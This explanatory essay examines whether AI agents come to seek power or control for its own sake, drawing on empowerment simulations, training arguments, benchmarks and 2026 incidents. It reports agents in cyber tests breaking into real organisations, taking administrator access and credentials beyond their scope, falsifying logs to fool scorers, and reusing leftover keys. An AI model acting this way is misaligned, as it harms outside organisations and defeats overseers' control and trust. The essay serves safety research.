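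Other researchers have added a reward for control to an ordinary task. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), Massari, Biehl and colleagues trained neural-network agents in small grid worlds where only success earned a task reward. In a world of three connected rooms, agents with an additional reward based on empowerment took an average of 0.67 million time steps to learn the task. Ordinary agents, which had only the task reward, took 6.7 million, counting each failed run as ten million, and agents with an additional reward for novelty took 0.33 million. The empowerment agents were the fastest in a task with a key and a corridor, but no faster than the ordinary agents in another task with a locked door.

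These agents had to learn how their world worked, so the results give some support to the idea that seeking control can lead an agent to explore, which Salge and colleagues had doubted. But the added reward only approximates empowerment, and the agents also had a task to complete, so we can't infer from their behaviour how much an agent would explore if control were its only goal.

### When several agents share a world

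Most real settings contain other agents, and one agent's control can depend on what the others do. In work that Salge and colleagues review, Capdepuy and colleagues found cases where an agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, and others where selfish agents all did well. In one grid world, the agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction, so an agent needed others around it to have anything to sense, but couldn't move in a crowd. Agents evolved to maximise their own empowerment formed clusters and other structures that balanced having others to sense with having room to move.

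Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extended the calculation to continuous movement. Each agent treats the others' possible actions as noise that interferes with its own influence. They first linked the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon and let each agent turn its own pendulum at the hinge. Each agent sensed only its own angle and looked 1.3 seconds ahead. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, although each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent. Neither reached that position when the torque limit was below about 0.5.

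The weaker agent lost control as a side effect of the tendon, not because the stronger one was trying to take it. Each agent chose its action as if the other would do nothing, and the stronger one gained only from influence over its own angle. When the researchers had one agent maximise the other's empowerment instead, the agent receiving help could get upright in many cases where it would have failed alone.

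Shah and colleagues then simulated a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn the same way as their neighbours. Under these rules alone, the flock soon settled on one direction, and each agent lost influence over its own heading. When each agent also steered to maximise its empowerment over its heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed much higher than in the ordinary flock, so in this case selfish agents preserved control for the group. The average doesn't show whether some agents did worse than others.

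Charlesworth and Turner (2019) found nearly the opposite with a similar objective. Their agents saw their neighbours as a pattern on a simple retina and tried to keep as many different future patterns open as possible. They stayed together and flew in the same direction. Shah and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to what the agents sense, but the two studies also differ in how the agents move and plan, so this isn't a controlled comparison. It does suggest that knowing agents keep their options open is little help in predicting how a group will behave, unless we also know which options count.

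The AI researcher Harris ran gridworld experiments on agents that don't want control for its own sake. He used POWER, a measure that averages over possible goals, and extended it to two agents representing a human and a dominant AI. Their terminal goals were unrelated, so neither had a reason to want the other to fail. Even so, they tended to compete over states that were useful for many goals, and positions that were better for the AI tended to be worse for the human. The effect was stronger when the two agents could not occupy the same square.

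Foresight may partly explain this. In a maze with a single agent, POWER is about equal at every junction when the agent's discount factor is 0.01, but concentrated in a few central squares when it is 0.99. If several far-sighted agents shared the maze, they would have fewer good places to compete for. The human stood to lose in these experiments, but the setup made the AI dominant from the start. Harris considers this setup a useful model of the long-run limit, but a much less useful one of the period before it.

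### Why the agents stopped expanding

These experiments show that an agent whose only purpose is control can behave in an organised way and build things that last. None shows an agent whose control keeps growing. Control levelled off most clearly for the climbing agent in the block world. Its empowerment rose until about turn 700, and it then more or less stayed at the top of its staircase.

The likely reason is that only control over the agent's own position counted. The world had 72 positions, so the agent's empowerment could never exceed log₂ 72 = 6.17 bits. Another staircase would have increased it only by letting the agent reach new positions within 15 actions. The other experiments with a fixed set of readings had similar limits, which resulted from the designers' choices.

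| Experiment | What counted | Horizon | Most readings possible | Ceiling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Position | 5 steps | 100 | 6.64 |
| Cart and pole | Pole angle | 10 pushes | 101 | 6.66 |
| Evolved sensor | Strongest sampling point | 4 steps | 20 | 4.32 |
| Staircases | Position | 15 actions | 72 | 6.17 |
| Lava bridge | Position | 15 actions | 150 | 7.23 |
| Spreading lava | Position | 15 actions | 168 | 7.39 |

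Longer horizons would not have removed these ceilings. Even on an endless empty grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 221 cells in ten steps and 20,201 in a hundred, so a horizon ten times as long raises its empowerment only from 7.8 to 14.3 bits. Klyubin and colleagues note that empowerment jumps when the horizon reaches something new, such as an object the agent can move. Growth in empowerment therefore depends much more on what the world contains than on how far ahead the agent looks.

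A different sensor could have changed the result in the block world. If the agent had also sensed which of the 72 cells were filled, the ceiling set by its sensor would have risen to at least 72 bits. Its actions would then have been the limit, since 15 choices among twelve options can carry at most 53.8 bits. Salge and colleagues expect that sensing nearby blocks would give an agent reasons to build more varied structures. They didn't run that version, so it is unknown whether the agent would have kept building past turn 700.

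We therefore can't take the levelling off as evidence that control-seeking is naturally limited. The experiments also don't support the claim that such an agent would expand without end, because none of the agents could add a sensor or an actuator to itself. On a real computer network, an agent with the right permissions can do the equivalent by creating new accounts and connecting new data feeds. Salge and colleagues suggested trying empowerment on a robot that shapes its own tools out of hot glue, to see whether it would alter its body just to have more influence on the world.

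## Whether training makes language models want control for itself

Most of the simulated agents in those experiments sought control because researchers had made it their objective. Developers don't normally give language models such an objective. They train a neural network to predict text and then adjust it, often with reinforcement learning, until it gives useful answers or completes tasks. If such a model came to want control for its own sake, the cause would probably be what this training happened to reward.

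### How a means could become an end

In 2024 Turner, posting on the Alignment Forum as turntrout, argued that AI agents might come to seek power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they had for seeking it. He expects people to want AI systems that complete tasks reliably on their own, and argues that making them reliable will reinforce behaviour that completes tasks, which will carry over to new situations. Many tasks involve gaining power, so training will repeatedly reinforce the steps the AI takes to gain it. He thinks there is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the network will make the AI seek power for itself when it can, and not just for the user's benefit.

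Suppose a company trains an agent to repair servers, and most repairs need a permission the agent doesn't start with. Training rewards the whole series of steps that ends in a working server. The agent could learn to ask for only the permissions a repair needs, or to ask for every permission on offer. If every training task needs every permission on offer, both rules earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the narrower one.

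Adding training tasks that don't need the extra access may not do much to stop an agent from asking for it. Suppose asking for a spare permission loses the agent 1 point of reward, and one task in twenty turns out to need the permission, which saves 30 points. Always asking is then worth 30/20 − 1 = 0.5 points per task more than never asking, so training will favour it. If the agent could tell in one task out of ten that the permission was useless, not asking in those tasks would earn only another 0.1 points per task on average, so training would push the agent only weakly towards being selective.

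Some training tasks, such as running a firm's computers for a month, offer many chances to gain permissions, while others, such as maths problems, offer none. The last premise is the most doubtful. The key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but that agent was trained on only one kind of maze. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about when it is appropriate to ask for access, which may help it learn the narrower rule.

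The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised a related worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training searches through many possible policies and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence may score well because good performance is a way to gain influence, and training can't distinguish it by score alone from a policy that simply does the task. Christiano thought that influence-seeking patterns, once present, would tend to expand their influence. His mechanism could work even if no training task involved gaining power, whereas Turner's needs many tasks that do. Christiano's also assumes a policy that performs well for strategic reasons, while Turner's agent needs only a habit of gaining power.

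### The dispute between Turner and Gwern

Turner predicted that AI agents will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. Turner also predicted that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't seem to be part of a larger plan for gaining power.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that both predictions already seemed true and that neither needed an intrinsic drive to explain it. A flexible model is easy to steer, and it can follow useful rules of thumb without being able to explain their purpose. Any sensible agent facing unpredictable tasks would keep some savings or buy a little extra computing power. He compared this to buying insurance, which usually pays nothing but is sometimes worth having. Gwern also doubted that it mattered whether some component inside the network "wanted" power, since a movement can serve a purpose even though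 the muscles producing it have none and simply contract when signalled.

Another commenter put this to Turner and relayed his answer. Turner said that Gwern had his point backwards. He said the agent as a whole has the intrinsic desire for power, and its components aren't small agents with desires. The components also aren't seeking power to serve a broader plan, because there doesn't have to be one. Gwern wrote that he didn't understand the answer, and the exchange ended there. A third commenter suggested that gaining power might work so often that an AI would lean towards gaining too much of it.

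Gwern is right that taking a spare permission isn't evidence of an intrinsic drive if the agent can't be sure what it will need. But the two views imply different behaviour once the agent knows the spare is useless. An agent that keeps reserves as insurance should then stop taking them, while an agent with the habit Turner describes might continue. Clear information about what a task requires would therefore be enough to restrain the first agent but might not restrain the second.

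### Tests that score written answers

Researchers have tested language models for power-seeking since at least 2023, when the MACHIAVELLI benchmark measured how far they traded ethical behaviour for reward in text-based games. If power helps the player win, such a game can't separate a desire for power from a desire to win. In InstrumentalEval, which He and colleagues introduced in 2025, models instead write responses to 76 scenarios covering shutdown evasion, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour in question.

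The wording of some scenarios invites that behaviour. In one, the model is helping to organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. It is asked to include steps that people might not immediately notice, and is asked whether it would consider subtle approaches. A model that proposes something underhand may just be answering the question. The model also gains nothing, since it only describes what it would do.

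Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how much a short text added to each scenario could change the results for six versions of the Qwen3 model. One text encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other required openness and compliance with human overrides. For the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, the judge found the behaviour in 81.69 per cent of responses with the encouraging text and 2.82 per cent with the restraining one. This gap of 79 percentage points shrank to 35 for the same-sized version without instruction training, which suggests that much of the effect came from the model having learned to do as the prompt asks. Refusals also accounted for some of the drop with the restraining text.

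Hoscilowicz's results can't confirm Turner's prediction that models are easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, because he didn't try steering them towards anything unrelated, such as saving electricity. A few words also moved the models away from power. He ran no version without added text, so the results don't show what the models would have done unprompted.

Changes over the course of training bear more directly on Turner's argument. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ran InstrumentalEval on 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions saved during training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse ones, and then by reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, such as maths and code.

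| Stage of training | Responses judged to show the behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Between the first and last of these stages, 13 scenarios stopped producing the behaviour and three started. The abstract and the main text give different p-values for the fall, but all are below 0.05. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though the researchers tested only its first and last stages.

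The peak at step 200 is less certain than the fall. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of responses at that step, compared with 88 per cent for the final model. The researchers also capped responses at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). This could have lowered the later scores if the model had learned to reason for longer and reached the limit before describing a plan.

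These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are a weak test of Turner's argument, because solving maths and coding problems rarely involves gaining power. Alparslan and colleagues similarly point out that the rewards give the model little direct reason to acquire resources or preserve itself. A better test would compare stages of training on long tasks in which the model had to obtain money, accounts or permissions.

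*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes asking a model multiple-choice questions about power in situations where nobody has given it a task, so that it has no task to seek power for. It treats the share of power-seeking answers as a measure of the model's preference for power as an end, and measures power-seeking during tasks separately. The answers could still have other explanations. The model gives up nothing by choosing an option on a questionnaire, and it may be answering as it thinks an AI character would, or picking up on which answer the wording favours.

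Dramatic scenarios with simulated actions have similar problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation, one of which put 16 models in staged crises where they faced shutdown. The models acted to preserve themselves, but sometimes they reasoned about their value to the organisation, and a harmful act was the only option that preserved their goal. The review rates the evidence as weakly positive and concludes that this evidence can't yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger. Neither study tested whether models would quietly acquire resources.

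### Tests that offer more access than a task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to offering surplus access. Each of its 544 scenarios has a task and six simulated tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones. Two judge models and human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task on its own. In one example, the user asks about a calendar, and the agent can use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also reach emails and files.

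The researchers made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as lost connections. The agent had five turns, enough to try all three narrow tools. The researchers counted how often it used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 per cent of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9 per cent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent.

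Most of these choices look like attempts to finish the task. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 after one narrow tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. If it had valued broad access for its own sake, it would have had no reason to wait for an error. Models also most often chose tools that gave administrator rights or skipped a safety check, which could help them get past an obstacle. They were least likely to choose tools that affected more users or systems than the task required, although a control-maximising agent should favour such tools.

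The agent didn't need the broad tool in this test, but it may have expected that tool to be more reliable. The agent also calls a tool only once to do a job, so it gains no lasting access. The scenarios don't ask the agent to seek power, so it is less likely than in InstrumentalEval that the agent was just following the prompt.

Yang and colleagues also showed that training can change the tendency. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to penalise early use of broad tools. Its use of unnecessarily broad tools fell from 64.9 to 27.0 per cent. Ordinary safety training did not reduce the tendency in Qwen2.5-7B. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut the model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent.

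*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave models much more freedom. Seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer inside an isolated test environment, where they could run any command. Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without gaining extra power, but where extra power offered some advantage. For example, a model setting up remote login might add its own key to the administrator account so it could return later.

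Azarm and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment, with or without a threat to terminate the model if it passed too few tests, and with or without a warning that someone would review its methods. Each of the seven models did 400 tasks, for a total of 2,800. A judge model flagged 51 of these (1.8 per cent) for power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the judge could detect power-seeking, the researchers instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and resist termination in 40 runs, and the judge flagged all of them.

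Even these low rates include behaviour with other causes. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished its task and started on the next one in the list before anyone had assigned it, guessing the instructions from the task's name. The researchers think this was more confusion than strategy. Flags were about nine times as common on tasks that took 16 to 20 turns as on those that took five or fewer, which again suggests that models seek more access when they are stuck.

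The rates could also be too low. The researchers told the judge not to flag unnecessary use of administrator rights if it was standard practice. This helps explain why GPT-5.2 scored 1.5 per cent here but nearly 10 per cent on the test of broad tools, which counted every unnecessary use. Human reviewers also checked only some of the tasks that the judge had passed. Grok 4 Fast may sometimes seek power even though it scored zero. If its 400 tasks had been independent, a true rate of 0.7 per cent would still have produced no cases about one time in sixteen, and tasks within the same conversation aren't independent.

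A model may also refuse to stop because it doubts that the order is genuine, and a simple count of refusals would not distinguish this from resistance to shutdown. Azarm and colleagues sometimes sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its work, with a code that the model had seen in its instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs. Claude said that the alert came in a user message and was probably an attempt to trick it, while GPT-5.2 asked for proof that the alert was genuine. A model's stated reason may not be its real one, but caution about impostors explains the refusals at least as well as a wish to keep control. The researchers recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking.

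The researchers describe the version with no threat and no warning as a measure of intrinsic propensity. It shows what models do when unprovoked, which is a weaker sense of "intrinsic" than wanting power as an end. The model still has a task, and extra access might help with it. An agent that added a login key in this version might want to keep its access, or might be preparing for the next task in the same run.

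### Measuring how much control an agent has

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured agents' influence directly, using effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between the actions an agent tends to choose and later states of the world. Calculating it doesn't require searching for the action distribution that would maximise this information.

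Text is difficult to work with because many sentences can describe the same state. The method therefore converts each observation into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains networks to score how well a later observation fits the present one, once with knowledge of the agent's action and once without. The average difference between the two scores estimates what the action contributes. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states in a similar order to those values.

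On three of four simulated websites, agents with more effective empowerment, meaning they steered their surroundings more, also earned more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. This fits Turner's premise that completing tasks often involves gaining influence, but it doesn't show that training had made the agents value influence. The relationship didn't hold on the fourth site, a shop, where agents had plenty of influence but seem to have struggled to reason about prices. It also didn't hold in a customer-service test where nearly every attempt failed. Weaker models scored higher on empowerment there because they made up a wide variety of invalid commands and got equally varied error messages back.

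Song and colleagues also tested whether their measure could detect an agent gaining access. They turned off automatic login for a shopping site's administration pages and put the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory found the details and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored an average of 0.27 bits, against −0.09 for invalid ones. The gap was clear, although the negative score is an estimation error, since true mutual information can't be negative.

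The agent couldn't do its task without logging in, so its success doesn't show whether it wanted access for its own sake. The researchers note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean that an agent seeks power. Their measure would be more informative if the task gave no reason to log in. It could then identify moments when an agent gained control it had no use for, without anyone listing suspicious actions in advance.

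### An experiment that would separate the motives

None of these tests makes an agent give something up for access that it knows is useless. An experiment could do this by giving the agent an ordinary job, such as correcting a spreadsheet, and all the tools it needed. While it worked, a routine menu would offer it extra kinds of access. Accepting one would use up one of a limited number of steps and so lower the agent's score slightly. The agent would have seen in earlier rounds that the extra access never helped, which would address Gwern's point about insurance.

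One extra could be lasting access to another team's server, which is irrelevant to the spreadsheet but might be useful to an agent with other plans. Another could be a switch for a test light that affects nothing else. A control-maximising agent should want the switch because it adds an effect the agent could produce and observe, but it's hard to think of a plan that would need it. A third could be a decorative badge that gives no control over anything. An agent that paid for the badge as often as for the others might simply be accepting whatever was on the menu.

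| What drives the agent | Access the task needs | Another team's server | Test light | Badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current task | Takes | Declines | Declines | Declines |
| A longer-term plan | Takes | Takes if it fits the plan | Declines | Declines |
| Control for its own sake | Takes | Takes | Takes | Declines |
| A habit of taking access | Takes | Probably takes | May take | Declines |
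| Accepting what is offered | Takes | Takes | Takes | Takes |

The researchers could also make the agent sacrifice more of the spreadsheet job for each extra, to see when it began to refuse. An agent that gave up one step in a hundred for the server but not five would have a much weaker preference than one that let the job fail. A sample of 400 offers of each extra could be enough. If the agent accepted the server 5 per cent of the time and the badge 1 per cent, the difference would be more than three times its standard error, provided the offers were independent.

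To reduce the effects of role-play and prompting, researchers should leave power, shutdown and AI safety out of the instructions, and repeat the test with different wording and without giving the model a character to play. If the model's choices changed greatly with the wording, as they did in Hoscilowicz's tests, they would be weak evidence of a stable goal.

Turner's argument is also partly about causes, so testing it would require comparing training methods. Researchers could train two copies of a model on equally difficult tasks, one on tasks that often required it to gain permissions and the other on tasks that came with every permission needed. If only the first copy later gave something up to get access it had no use for, that would be good evidence that training had turned a means into something closer to an end. If neither copy did, Turner's last premise would look less likely, at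 least for that amount of training.

A negative result would be weaker evidence against Christiano's influence-seeking patterns than against the habit Turner describes. A policy that performed well in order to gain influence would have a reason to decline the server if it suspected a test, because accepting might lose it more influence than the server would provide. Turner's habit involves no such calculation, so the experiment would be more likely to detect it.

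## What AI agents have done beyond their assigned tasks

In 2026, AI agents being tested by AI companies broke into the computers of real organisations. These incidents are observational evidence, since nobody designed them to reveal a motive, but it is useful to ask whether each agent's task explains the access it took. An agent that takes access to get a better score should stop seeking access when it no longer helps, while an agent with a habit of taking access, which could amount to intrinsic power-seeking, might continue.

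An agent can try to complete its task in ways the task doesn't permit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions of the company's agents as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", although most of the actions seem to have been attempts to pass a test.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep offline reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal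 research model, trained for persistence and for working with other agents, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, did the rest.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

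Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks. They could have passed by submitting it, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. So they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the motive as a search for solutions to steal, but Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more. They note that many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

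The researchers had AI agents classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack in the hour when it gained the most recruits. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
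| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 per cent in solutions or other agents' records, though the researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials look most like they were seeking control, but at least 63 of them must also have been interested in the scorer, and an agent looking for a way to cheat has good reason to want credentials.

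The tasks themselves are better evidence, because they don't depend on what the agents wrote. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. If the agents had wanted access for its own sake, those with solvable tasks should have been interested too. Part of the gap may exist because agents with solvable tasks could finish and leave before they found the board.

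Some agents also did things that would make little sense if they were maximising control. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to attack. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead. Others volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, to give the rest of the group information. An agent that wanted control for itself would avoid that, because it has no control once its run ends. Several volunteers reasoned that they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chance of passing. This behaviour fits agents that want a good score and are inclined to help others like them, but it doesn't rule out that they wanted control for the group.

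The agents built sensors of a kind, setting up alerts to show when the scorer read a flag and automatic logs of when their computing environments reset. They also falsified parts of at least 96 of their own records, out of the roughly 1,300 the researchers examined. They were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, whereas a control-maximising agent would in theory conceal its access to keep it. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step, but rarely about hiding from people.

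### Signs of a habit

OpenAI's review of the research model's training gives more support to the view that this behaviour is a habit. Some training tasks were impossible to complete as intended because a tool was missing or broken, and agents earned reward when they got round the problem by breaking into the systems around them. In one task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface had no option for this. The agent gave itself full administrator rights over the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

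This is close to how Turner thought training could produce a drive for power. But OpenAI found the probing especially common when the expected tools were unavailable or not working. The agents seem to have learned to look for more access when stuck, which is a narrower habit than taking any access they can get. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern in tests by Yang and colleagues. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was out of scope but went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it".

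Some of the access is harder to explain as an attempt to get a better score. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an internal server. They then gained control of a wider cluster of OpenAI's machines. In theory, agents would keep access because it could be useful later, and here it was. But this doesn't show that the earlier agents had left it for that purpose.

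OpenAI generally attributes its models' actions to their attempts to solve the evaluations, but its account of the events of 19 July describes what the agents reached without giving a specific reason for each step. The outside researchers' remit ended on 13 July, so their findings about motive don't cover these later events. The evidence on the Hugging Face attack suggests that the agents sought access as a means to a score, and that training had made them more willing to break rules when stuck. There is too little evidence about 19 July to tell whether the agents sought access for the same reason or wanted control for its own sake.

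### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Each model's task was to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them.

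In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but didn't stop. In two runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a piece of malicious software as a step towards its flag. It needed an account to publish the software, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number. When they all failed, it found another email provider and carried on. Each step was a means of reaching the flag, though the attempts to get money could look like a drive to accumulate resources if seen alone. The software ran on 15 real systems and gave the model a security company's credentials,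 which it used to reach more of that company's infrastructure.

The third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real and unrelated to the challenge. Although this happened only once, it is some of the clearest evidence in these incidents against a tendency to take access, because the model stopped using access it already had.

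Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. The company was judging its own products, though it was arranging an independent review by METR. Even so, the details it published in all three cases are consistent with the models seeking access to get the flag.

### The UK government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had a similar problem from 25 to 28 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but whether Mythos 5 was more prone to such behaviour depends on how many runs each model had. AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm (technical paper,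 quoted in Willison, 2026).

The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and, as Out-Law reports, hadn't told them explicitly what they must not do with it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents took these actions while trying to complete the challenge, and quotes AISI on signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours". An agent might deceive people to get a flag or to keep access, so deception alone doesn't show which of these the agents were after. The setting suggests they were after the flag, but only weakly. Because the attempts failed, nobody could see what the agents would have done with access they no longer needed.

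AISI found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts an out-of-scope or prohibited action as cheating only if the agent takes it to achieve the task's goal, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model takes access that has nothing to do with its task.

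OpenAI's *Safety overview* of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, claims that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, disputes this, citing simulated tests by AISI. When it was unclear whether the internet was in scope, Astra took malicious actions up to 12 per cent of the time. These included supply-chain attacks on open-source providers, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. According to the post, Astra also often took out-of-scope actions without the user's permission.

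OpenAI and AISI could both be right, because a model may keep to its limits better than its predecessor and still exceed them in some tests. A control-maximising agent would want the control over many machines that a supply-chain attack can provide. But an agent might also use such an attack just to get a single flag, and the rate of such attacks alone doesn't show which goal the agent had.

### Alibaba's ROME

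ROME, an agent trained by researchers at Alibaba, is a better candidate for the habit reading. They reported that during training it gained network access and used computing power without being asked. Its instructions therefore don't explain what it took, but unrequested access can still be useful for a task. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to enter Hugging Face either, and they had a reason connected with their score. To decide between the two readings for ROME, we would need to know whether the extra access could have raised its reward, or had done so earlier in training.

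### What the incidents leave uncertain

These cases are few, and we know about them because somebody noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't detected the intrusions. At OpenAI, a security alert in June had led staff to agents misusing an internal server, but the staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. An agent that quietly kept a permission it didn't need might not attract attention the way attacks on outsiders do, so we can infer little from these cases about how common that quieter behaviour is.

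Apart from ROME, the agents in these incidents were taking hacking tests. Almost any access might help an agent break into something, so their behaviour is easy to explain by the task. It would be much harder to explain in this way why an agent correcting a spreadsheet kept access to another team's server.

The testers had also switched off some of the safeguards that protect public versions of the models. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software used in its public products, so these rates can't be applied to everyday use. Such a large drop is also evidence against a drive for control that operates regardless of instructions, at least in the models OpenAI tested.

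Investigators inferred motives mainly from the models' written reasoning, which may not show what caused their behaviour. OpenAI's agents wrote openly about cheating, so they probably weren't hiding a further plan. A habit of seeking access is harder to rule out, because an agent that learned one in training might still give a task-related reason each time. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something interesting. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do, which it could have done either from habit or to complete its task.

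The outside researchers also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Newer models may make this work more difficult. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, describes Astra's reasoning as harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, preferably by independent researchers, to find out what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

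## How far a terminal goal limits accumulation

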